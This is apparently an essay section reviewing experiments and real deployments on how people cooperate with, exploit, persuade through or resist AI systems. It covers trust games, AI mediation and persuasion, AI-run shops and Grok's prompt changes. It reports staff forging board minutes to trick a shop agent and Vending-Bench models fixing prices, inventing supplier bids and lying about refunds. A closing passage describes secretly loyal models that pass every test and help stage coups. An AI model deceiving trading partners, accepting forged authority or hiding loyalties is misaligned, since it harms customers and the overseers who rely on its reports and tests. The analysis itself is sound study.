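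Opponents might also respond differently to a superhumanly capable AI, because they would have to consider whether it could outthink the entire government, which no finance minister had to consider with Glushkov. Some might fight the AI harder than they fought him, while others might compete to become its allies, as the cities of central Mexico did with Cortés.

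## Experiments with AI among people whose interests conflict

Researchers can create a small conflict of interest, add an AI, and see how people respond, though they can't rerun the Kano boycott with a more capable planner. Their experiments cover several problems an AI would face in carrying out a plan: people who take advantage of its cooperation, people who try to mislead it, groups that disagree, and opponents it needs to persuade. Most participants had a few dollars or less at stake.

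### Taking advantage of a cooperative AI

Economists use the trust game to study whether people repay cooperation. The first player can end the game at once, with 30 points each, or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. The points are worth real money.

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues ran this game with people in Japan and compared them with Americans who had played it for an earlier study, *Algorithm exploitation* (2021). Other participants played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each earns more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. In all, 600 people in Japan and 604 in the United States played one game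 each, knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated with the same probability as people in the same role, so the main difference from a human partner was that participants knew it was an AI.

| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
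| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

The Americans took advantage of the AI even though they expected it to cooperate. In the trust game, 83% of second players predicted that the AI would trust them, and second players made their own choice only after the AI had trusted them. Guilt may explain some of the difference between the countries. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, while Japanese participants who had done so rated theirs at 2.5.

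In the trust game, the Japanese participants also cooperated less with the AI than with people, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. So the results are good evidence that exploitation was weaker in Japan, but not that it was absent.

When the AI trusted Americans, it got 70 points from 34% of second players and nothing from the rest. That averages about 24 points, less than the 30 it could have had by ending the game at once. In Japan it averaged about 39. An AI trying to maximize its score would soon stop trusting Americans, and both players would then get 30 points instead of 70. People's greed could defeat a plan in the same way if the plan required the AI to make the first concession.

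A real plan would differ from these games in ways that mostly favour the AI. The participants played once, anonymously, for about $2 at most, and a second player who cheated the AI took nothing from any other participant. A region that tricked an AI into sending it extra vaccine would take that vaccine from patients elsewhere, and the AI could remember this and send less next time. The Japanese games also took place in summer 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot.

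An older experiment used an AI that could remember earlier rounds. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner, either a person or a bot running an algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged betrayal. The researchers told about half of the participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot, and misled the rest.

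Participants cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with people, mainly because cooperation between people broke down over the rounds while the bots kept it steady. But when participants knew their partner was a bot, cooperation was about ten percentage points lower, which cancelled the bots' advantage. Distrusting the bots probably cost participants money, since those who cooperated more tended to earn more. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that they would be better off treating the bot as if it were human, but this made no difference.

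A superhumanly capable AI that ran a well-known disarmament plan could hardly pass as human, and an honest one wouldn't try, but it might win back some cooperation in other ways. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* describes an experiment in which Americans and Japanese played a game with a partner from their own country or the other one. When the partner was from the other country, people cooperated 41% of the time with humans and 34% with machines. The partner's displayed emotions made a bigger difference. People cooperated 45% of the time when the emotions signalled cooperation and 29% when they signalled competition.

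### Gaming a rule that decides who gets paid

An AI that allocates money or medicine needs information about people, who may change their behaviour once they know how it uses that information. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested a way of handling such changes with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded data such as when they called and texted. Lenders in Kenya already used similar data to decide who could borrow.

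The researchers first measured how easily people could change their habits. In some weeks they paid participants to do more of one thing, for example offering 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent. Participants could easily send more texts, but receiving more calls was harder because it depended on other people.

In later weeks, the researchers offered some participants up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if the app guessed that they were high earners. Others could earn money if the app guessed that they were intelligent or used their phones a lot. The app guessed with one of two rules. A standard rule gave weight to the habits that had best predicted income in ordinary weeks, when high earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The other rule also allowed for gaming. It assumed that people would change each habit by an amount equal to

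reward per unit ÷ difficulty of changing the habit

and it used the weights that would give the best guesses after people had made these changes.

For example, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text a person sent, and the researchers estimated the difficulty of changing this habit at only 0.035. A typical participant who understood the rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 ÷ 0.035) to look richer. The second rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text, so the same person would send about 3 fewer. The second rule was somewhat less accurate in ordinary weeks in exchange for making gaming less worthwhile.

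The researchers also varied whether participants saw how the rule worked. The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment, averaged over the different guesses.

| | Participants didn't see the rule | Participants saw the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Rule that allowed for gaming | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Revealing the standard rule to participants made its error 23% larger. When participants saw the rule that accounted for gaming, its error was only 8% larger than the standard rule's error when kept secret. So an AI that expects people to mislead it can avoid much of the damage, even if it tells everyone how it makes its decisions.

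However, neither rule was accurate. Phone habits explained only about 2% of the variation in income, and the typical error was larger than the average payment of about $3. The samples were also small (252 weekly results for the standard rule when participants could see it, and 216 for the other rule), so the true benefit could be noticeably larger or smaller.

The participants gamed the rules at the researchers' invitation, but people also do it uninvited when more money is involved. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of a Colombian programme in which local officials learned how the government decided who was eligible. The manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget.

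A superhumanly capable AI might be able to use this method without months of paid trials. The researchers asked 177 people, from academics to online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The predictions matched the measured difficulty of changing each habit fairly well (a correlation of 0.75), and a much better forecaster could presumably come closer. The AI could also look for signals that are hard to fake, such as the number of burials in a region whose case numbers it doubted.

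But the people the AI was judging might have their own AI. Even in Nairobi, participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to game the rule as those at the 10th. If AI assistants made every signal easy to fake, the best rule would ignore all the signals and pay everyone the same. The outcome would then depend on whether the AI could observe anything that its opponents couldn't alter.

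### Mediating between people who disagree

The Kenyan participants wanted money from the researchers, but a mediator works with people who want different things from each other. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

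Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member wrote a private opinion and sent it to the AI. One language model drafted many statements the group might endorse, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. The members ranked these and criticised the winner. The AI then wrote revised versions, which the members also ranked.

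In one experiment, 75 groups compared the AI's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the AI's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so professional mediators might have done better.

The discussions also brought people's views closer together. On average, the majority's lead over the minority in a group grew by about eight percentage points, equivalent to about 4 people in every 100 changing sides. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't converge. But the procedure may have mattered more than the AI, because views converged by a similar amount in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

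Tessler and colleagues then organised a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. After participants discussed whether to reduce the number of people in prison, the share in favour rose from 60% to 75%. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions didn't change on Brexit, where most people had made up their minds years before.

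Nobody in these groups had anything material to lose, because no law depended on what they said about the retirement age or the minimum wage. An employer could endorse higher wages without having to pay them. The drug company in the disease case would also not be prepared to contribute in good faith, which Tessler and colleagues warn such a system needs from its participants.

Some people might exaggerate to get a better result. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that this is a particular danger when a system weighs how strongly people feel. The Habermas Machine uses only the order in which people rank the statements. This makes exaggeration less rewarding but can't remove every reason to vote dishonestly (see "What game theory shows about hidden interests, broken promises and threats"). A participant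 could also write a more extreme opinion than he held, and the AI would use it to predict his rankings.

The essay also describes a consultation with much higher stakes, about how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States, which began in the early 2000s. Doctors, patients and other members of the public helped to produce a new formula that weighs ten variables. Medical staff and patient groups praised it, but the process took 20 years. An AI could have drafted compromises in seconds, but any new formula makes some patients wait longer, and the Habermas Machine experiments can't show whether those patients would have agreed to it sooner.

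*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, a 2026 study, found that AI mediators suggested more trade-offs than human mediators did. It is more relevant here than studies of opinions because it concerns disputes, but a good suggestion ends a dispute only if the people who would lose something accept it.

### Talking people out of their opposition

An AI that could persuade anyone of anything would have little need for mediation. The strongest evidence on how persuasive AI has become is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026.

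In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI systems included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. To measure persuasion, the researchers compared these participants with people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

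The human persuaders had a strong incentive to do well, since the best in most groups could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion | AI's lead over them |
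|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI systems changed opinions by about 13 points on average, and none of the human persuaders clearly did better. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after one short conversation with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Even so, about half of the opponents who talked to an AI still didn't support the proposal.

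The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

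Across the groups, each doubling of the number of claims added roughly the same amount to the effect on opinion. Going from 12 to 37 claims added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, adding another 10 points would take more than 500 claims, which nobody could read in 14 minutes. This suggests that a faster version of present systems would soon stop gaining much. It isn't a limit on persuasion in general, because a superhumanly capable AI might find better arguments instead of more of them.

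### Persuading people to give up money

People lose nothing by changing a survey answer, whereas a minister who gives up his veto may lose influence. The fourth experiment came a little closer to the minister's situation. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

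Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to donate, but most of its advantage came from larger donations.

This result bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving away part of a bonus is a financial sacrifice, and the AI was about three times as effective as professionals. But most people are glad to help children at the cost of a few pence, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI could persuade a company to leave a profitable market, or win over someone like Garbuzov, the Soviet finance minister, who had much more than £1 to lose. Compensating such people might work better than arguing with them, but an adviser might not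 have the money or authority to do it.

### How long persuasion lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered, typically after about ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

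Whether this matters depends on how long the AI needs people to cooperate. A minister who licenses a cure may regret it a year later, but factories could already be producing it by then. Disarmament requires two governments to keep cooperating for years while generals, voters and newspapers try to influence them. An AI could repeat its arguments, but the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would preserve the effect or just annoy people.

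The AI would also need its opponents to listen. The participants had volunteered for a paid study, but a general who distrusted the AI could refuse to talk to it. Knowing that a message comes from an AI may be less of an obstacle. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that labeling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive. However, people in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated less with partners they believed to be bots, so a person may accept an AI's argument and still feel free to cheat it.

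### When a rival AI argues the other side

A drug company that opposed the AI's plan could use its own AI to lobby the minister. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant only one persuader at a time, so their results don't show how people respond when two AI systems try to persuade them of opposite things. If the two were equally persuasive and their effects cancelled out, the minister would end up about where he started. His decision would then depend on other things, such as which side he already trusted, which side could reach him more often, and what he stood to gain.

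A superhumanly capable AI would have an advantage over a weaker rival, but perhaps not a decisive one. If opposing effects subtract and claims work as they did in the experiments, a system that made three times as many claims as its opponent would be only about 4 points ahead. Understanding the minister better might matter more than making more claims. But the company's AI might not have to win the argument, because an unsure minister might delay the decision, and that could be all the company wanted.

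Honesty could put the first AI at a disadvantage. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. If the company's AI was willing to invent side effects, it could always make new claims, and an honest opponent would have to take time to refute them. An independent body that the minister trusted to check both sides' claims could reduce this disadvantage.

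The companies that supply AI could also decide which side wins. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could choose which positions their models argue for, even if both sides had equal access to the most persuasive systems. A developer with shares in the drug company could make its model argue poorly for the cure, and the health ministry might not notice. This would be a form of capture, and a more intelligent model would not prevent it.

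## What happens when organisations and customers deal with AI systems in use

The people in those experiments risked little and knew the study would soon end. Shops, courts and ports have used automated systems for months or years, among people with jobs, careers or profits to protect. None of these systems was superhumanly capable, and some were only scoring formulas, so many of their failures had nothing to do with anyone's greed.

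### Customers who talked a shop into giving things away

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shop and played the wholesaler. The model, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and wide authority to act on Anthropic's behalf. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system.

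Nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic, and they immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused to explain how to make harmful substances, but they talked it into handing out many discount codes. It also gave away goods, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

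The shop lost money, but its customers' bargaining caused only part of the loss. The steepest drop in its value came after Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, because it had quoted prices without checking the cost. It also didn't accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. These errors would have happened even if every customer had been honest. Customers who wanted the shop to succeed would not have asked for the free goods, though.

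For a second phase, Anthropic switched to the newer models Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. It showed Claudius what each item had cost, let it collect payment before ordering, and added a second AI, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Some of the generosity shifted to refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled.

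Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a simple procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Staff had also begun to tire of haggling, so discounts fell partly because Claudius faced less pressure. Staff could still mislead it. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion. Claudius believed this, then confused the name with the job and announced that the colleague was now the chief executive. The project's supervisors had to put Cash back in charge.

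Journalists had less reason than Anthropic's staff to protect the shop. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal installed a version in its newsroom, with $1,000 to start and a limit of $80 per purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. In an article carried by To Vima, the columnist Joanna Stern recounts that Claudius kept to its rules while a handful of people could message it, but not after nearly 70 journalists joined. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading it to hold a day of free goods. A colleague then invented a company rule against charging, and every price fell to zero. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

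Anthropic replaced this version with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. The pair refused to cut prices for a while. Then the same reporter forged a document that gave the business a mission of "fun, joy and excitement", and minutes of a board meeting that never took place, in which the board suspended Cash's authority. Cash accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the conversations had grown too long for the model to keep track of its goals. Anthropic's Logan Graham added that this model had fewer safeguards than the version the public uses. Both explanations concern the system's own weaknesses, but the journalists still had to exploit them. Claudius could have asked the supposed board members whether the meeting had taken place, since they were all in the same chat, but they were getting the free snacks and so had a reason to say it had.

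### Whether newer models are harder to cheat

More recent trials suggest that the weakness is shrinking. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) describes a test in which about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. They immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff. Its worst failures were its own mistakes. It lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the conference.

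This is encouraging but weak evidence. There were fewer staff at Fortune than at the Wall Street Journal, and a request for marijuana is easier to recognise as improper than a request for a discount. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that he doubted people could do much better than AI at running the vending machine in Anthropic's office, but his company has an interest in saying so.

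The number of attempts also matters. Suppose each attempt to cheat an AI has a 1% chance of success, and customers make 200 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. To reduce that to 10%, the AI would have to lower the success rate of each attempt to about 1 in 1,900. These figures are invented, but they show why a system can get much better at spotting tricks and still be cheated. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted more than 500 users at seven vending machines, and a national vaccine programme would deal with millions of people.

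Andon Labs has since given AI agents larger businesses. It gave one called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card to run Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The shop lost about $13,000 early on, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg story. The rent was probably a bigger problem than Luna's ordering too many kinds of scented candle, since it comes to about $250 a day, half of what Luna calculated the shop had to earn each day to break even.

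Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the shop had still made no profit by August. One employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, so for months it only issued warnings and arranged training. It recommended dismissal after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The worker may have taken advantage of a lenient manager or may have had trouble getting to work, and the attendance figures don't show which.

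The AI agent running a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm made mistakes without staff having to exploit it. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its stranger purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Some people doubt that such projects are mainly research. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop beyond advertising the company behind it.

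Stronger models seem to bargain better. In December 2025, Anthropic had AI agents trade the belongings of 69 employees in an office market. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, with its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People whose agent used the weaker model didn't notice they had done worse. But the employees weren't trying to trick each other's agents, so the test measured skill at honest haggling rather than resistance to fraud.

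Models that are harder to cheat may also be more willing to cheat others. Andon Labs runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which models manage a vending business. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that several earlier Claude models formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Opus 4.8 behaved better, fixing prices only occasionally, but earned less. Anthropic's assessment listed poor resistance to hostile agents as one of the reasons it earned less. Its successor, Opus 5, made a record profit while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

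These results don't imply that an honest AI must be gullible. A good shopkeeper can politely refuse a discount. Anthropic suspects that Claudius was gullible because it had trained the underlying models to be helpful, so they made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A superhumanly capable AI would presumably recognise flattery and badly forged documents. It would have more trouble with a well-placed official who sent it real documents containing false numbers, because detecting those would require information from another source.

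### Judges who set aside a risk score

Officials can disregard an AI that only advises them, so they don't need to trick it. American courts provide the longest record of this. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial, and many courts give the judge a score estimating the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit another crime.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used New York City records to compare judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. They calculated that following the algorithm could reduce crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They assumed that the algorithm made the decisions, as a ruler or trusted delegate would.

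A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk score and made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk, but a judge could override the default by giving a reason. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million cases. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without paying, whereas judges granted this to about 29% at the first decision. Judges became more lenient after the law took effect, but over the next few years they drifted back towards their old habits. The share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also rose.

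The departures from the score didn't affect everyone equally. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with a larger white population also adopted the default more readily. Both patterns favoured white defendants, and the gap between Black and white defendants in receiving lenient bail grew after the reform.

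Self-interest may explain part of the judges' caution. Kentucky elects its judges, and if a judge releases someone who then kills, the press may report it before the next election. A judge who jails a harmless person will seldom hear of the mistake. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Albright compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with similar cases in which they didn't. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made leniency considerably more likely, even though the judge had the same information about risk. Albright suggests that the recommendation protects a judge's reputation, because the judge can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime.

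If this is right, an AI adviser could sometimes make use of officials' self-interest. A drug regulator who fears blame for a bad approval might approve a drug more readily if a respected AI had publicly recommended it. But he might also hesitate to approve a drug the AI had advised against, even if he had good reasons to approve it.

Judges can also reject a score because they care about something it doesn't measure. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac (2019) studied Virginia, which gave judges risk scores when they sentenced people for certain felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who got high scores because young people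 are more likely to reoffend. This leniency fits a long tradition of treating the young as less to blame.

A judge gains nothing by sparing a 19-year-old, so this is a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing. Part of the gain researchers predicted was not a gain by the judges' standards. The tools may also explain some of the disappointing results. Kentucky used a simple checklist, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues used machine learning on detailed records, and nobody knows how Kentucky's judges would have treated better predictions. A superhumanly capable adviser could make much better predictions and explain each recommendation in terms the judge cared about. It would still have to persuade an elected judge to accept a personal risk for the benefit of a stranger in jail.

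### Dockworkers and port automation

Workers who expect a machine to leave them worse off have more reason to resist it than judges do. In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days at ports from Maine to Texas. They won a pay rise of about 62% over six years, then spent three more months negotiating over automation. The contract they ratified in February 2025, which runs until September 2030, bans fully automated terminals and equipment. It allows employers to introduce partly automated equipment only under rules that protect jobs and staffing levels.

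The union argued that automation would take away its members' well-paid work, which doesn't require a degree, and that the port towns where they live would lose the money they spend there. It said that shipping companies, most of them foreign-owned, had made record profits during the pandemic and would keep most of the savings from automation. It also argued that automated ports are vulnerable to hackers and don't move cargo any faster. Donald Trump, then president-elect, took the union's side in December 2024, saying that the savings were nowhere near as great as the harm automation does to workers.

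The claim about speed has some support. The consulting firm McKinsey (2018) found in *The Future of Automated Ports* that automation had cut ports' operating costs by 15 to 35% but had also reduced their productivity by 7 to 15%. So the union may have blocked savings for the employers more than faster deliveries for everyone else. The dockworkers are plainly self-interested, since a driverless crane takes away a driver's income, but that doesn't make their argument unsound.

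Automation is also slow where unions permit it. The West Coast dockworkers' union accepted employers' right to automate in 2008, yet more than a decade later only a few terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach had automated their cargo handling. The equipment is expensive, and installing it disrupts a working port. Some of the delay on the East Coast would therefore have happened even without the union's contract there.

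In 1960, the same West Coast union agreed to let employers mechanise the docks in return for about $5 million a year for pensions and guaranteed pay. A superhumanly capable AI that designed a much better port would have a larger gain to share. However, dockworkers' power comes from being able to stop the cargo, and a fully automated port would remove it. Once their jobs had gone, they could do little if the employers stopped paying. This is the same kind of commitment problem that makes declining states fight. The AI could reduce it by paying the workers in advance or giving them shares in the port.

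### Gains that shrink before they reach the final product

Large gains from AI can also fade without any visible opposition. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads showed no corresponding increase. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of companies, found a similar gap. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

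These figures don't measure motives, so they are not evidence that middle managers sabotaged the AI to save their jobs. People have to review and test the extra code, and if they work at their old speed, they will delay a release even if they are eager for it, as in Jones's model of research. Users may not need more software. Companies might also have spent their savings on the AI itself, or competition might have forced them to pass the savings on through lower prices.

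Self-interest could even have raised the first number. Programmers who are judged by how much code they produce can use AI to produce more, whether or not anyone needs it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare teams that use the same tools but have different incentives. For example, they could check whether AI-assisted work reaches customers sooner in companies that have promised not to cut staff. The dockworkers' contract is better evidence of deliberate resistance, because the union stated its aim and wrote it into the terms.

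### Owners who change what an AI tells people

Customers and workers usually can't change an AI system itself, but its owners can. Elon Musk's company xAI says the aim of its chatbot Grok is to seek the truth as fully as possible. Several changes to Grok in 2025 were relevant to that aim.

In February, users discovered that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had modified the prompt without authorisation, in breach of its policies. It promised stricter reviews and began publishing Grok's prompts.

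In July, xAI added an instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The company apologised and said that a change to the surrounding code, active for 16 hours, had made Grok imitate extreme posts by users. The same month, people noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with the company, and instructed it to rely on its own analysis instead.

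If these explanations are accurate, the owner didn't direct the worst episodes. Employees caused the first two, and the last two were mostly errors. *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025) provides stronger evidence of the owner's influence. The New York Times put political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that by July, its answers to more than half of them had moved to the right. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. By the next day, Grok was naming low birth rates, a long-standing concern of Musk's.

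Musk may sincerely believe that the earlier answers were biased and that the changes made Grok more truthful, so the record doesn't prove capture, meaning that an owner knowingly abandoned a stated aim. But it shows that a few people could, within a day, change what an AI told millions of users, and that the users had little say. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders notice such changes, but it would not reveal a bias that a company had trained into the model.

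Greater intelligence would do little to protect an AI's answers from its owner's self-interest. Grok's answers changed because the model followed its instructions. A smarter but equally obedient model would follow them more skilfully, and could choose slanted evidence that users found hard to fault. In the disease case, a superhumanly capable AI whose owner sold lifelong treatments might argue convincingly that a single-dose cure needed ten more years of research, even if it didn't.

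### How a small group could use obedient AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that owners might use AI to take over a country. It starts from the fact that nobody can seize or hold power alone. A coup needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Judges and dockworkers can delay a useful plan by refusing to cooperate, but the same ability to refuse also protects people against a dictator.

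Advanced AI could make those helpers unnecessary. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. The first is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. A president who replaced soldiers and civil servants with AI systems built to obey him could give an illegal order without worrying that anyone would disobey or leak it. The second is secret loyalty. An AI company's chief executive, or a few of its engineers, could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its users. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and governments might install the successors in their armies without knowing about the loyalty. The third is exclusive access. A group with the only copies of a system that excelled at planning, hacking and weapons design might gain an advantage over the rest of the state before anyone else understood what the system could do.

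The main weakness of the argument is that it depends on AI doing much more than it does today. No army could replace most of its soldiers with machines in 2026, and a chatbot with a secret loyalty can't take a parliament by force. A government would also have to hand over military power without proper checks, which generals have their own reasons to oppose. But a government might hurry if it feared that a rival state would automate its forces first. Hidden loyalties are also hard to rule out, since a well-trained model could behave normally in every test and act on its loyalty only at the right moment.

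A president's opponents could also use AI, to detect a plot or defend a ministry's computers. This protection depends on how evenly the best systems are spread. If one company were a year ahead of the others and progress were fast, its leaders might face no serious opposition from other AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that several institutions share access to the most capable systems. They also want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and outside experts to check models for secret loyalties.

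An AI trained to refuse some of its owners' orders is also harder for them to correct if its goals are wrong. A partial solution is to have it obey its owners within the law and to let no single person rewrite its instructions. The AI would then refuse an order to arrest the opposition but accept a lawful order to shut down. This would work less well against a leader who already controlled the courts or could change the law, since the AI would have to decide for itself whether the leader's orders were still legitimate.

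## Competition among AI developers and governments

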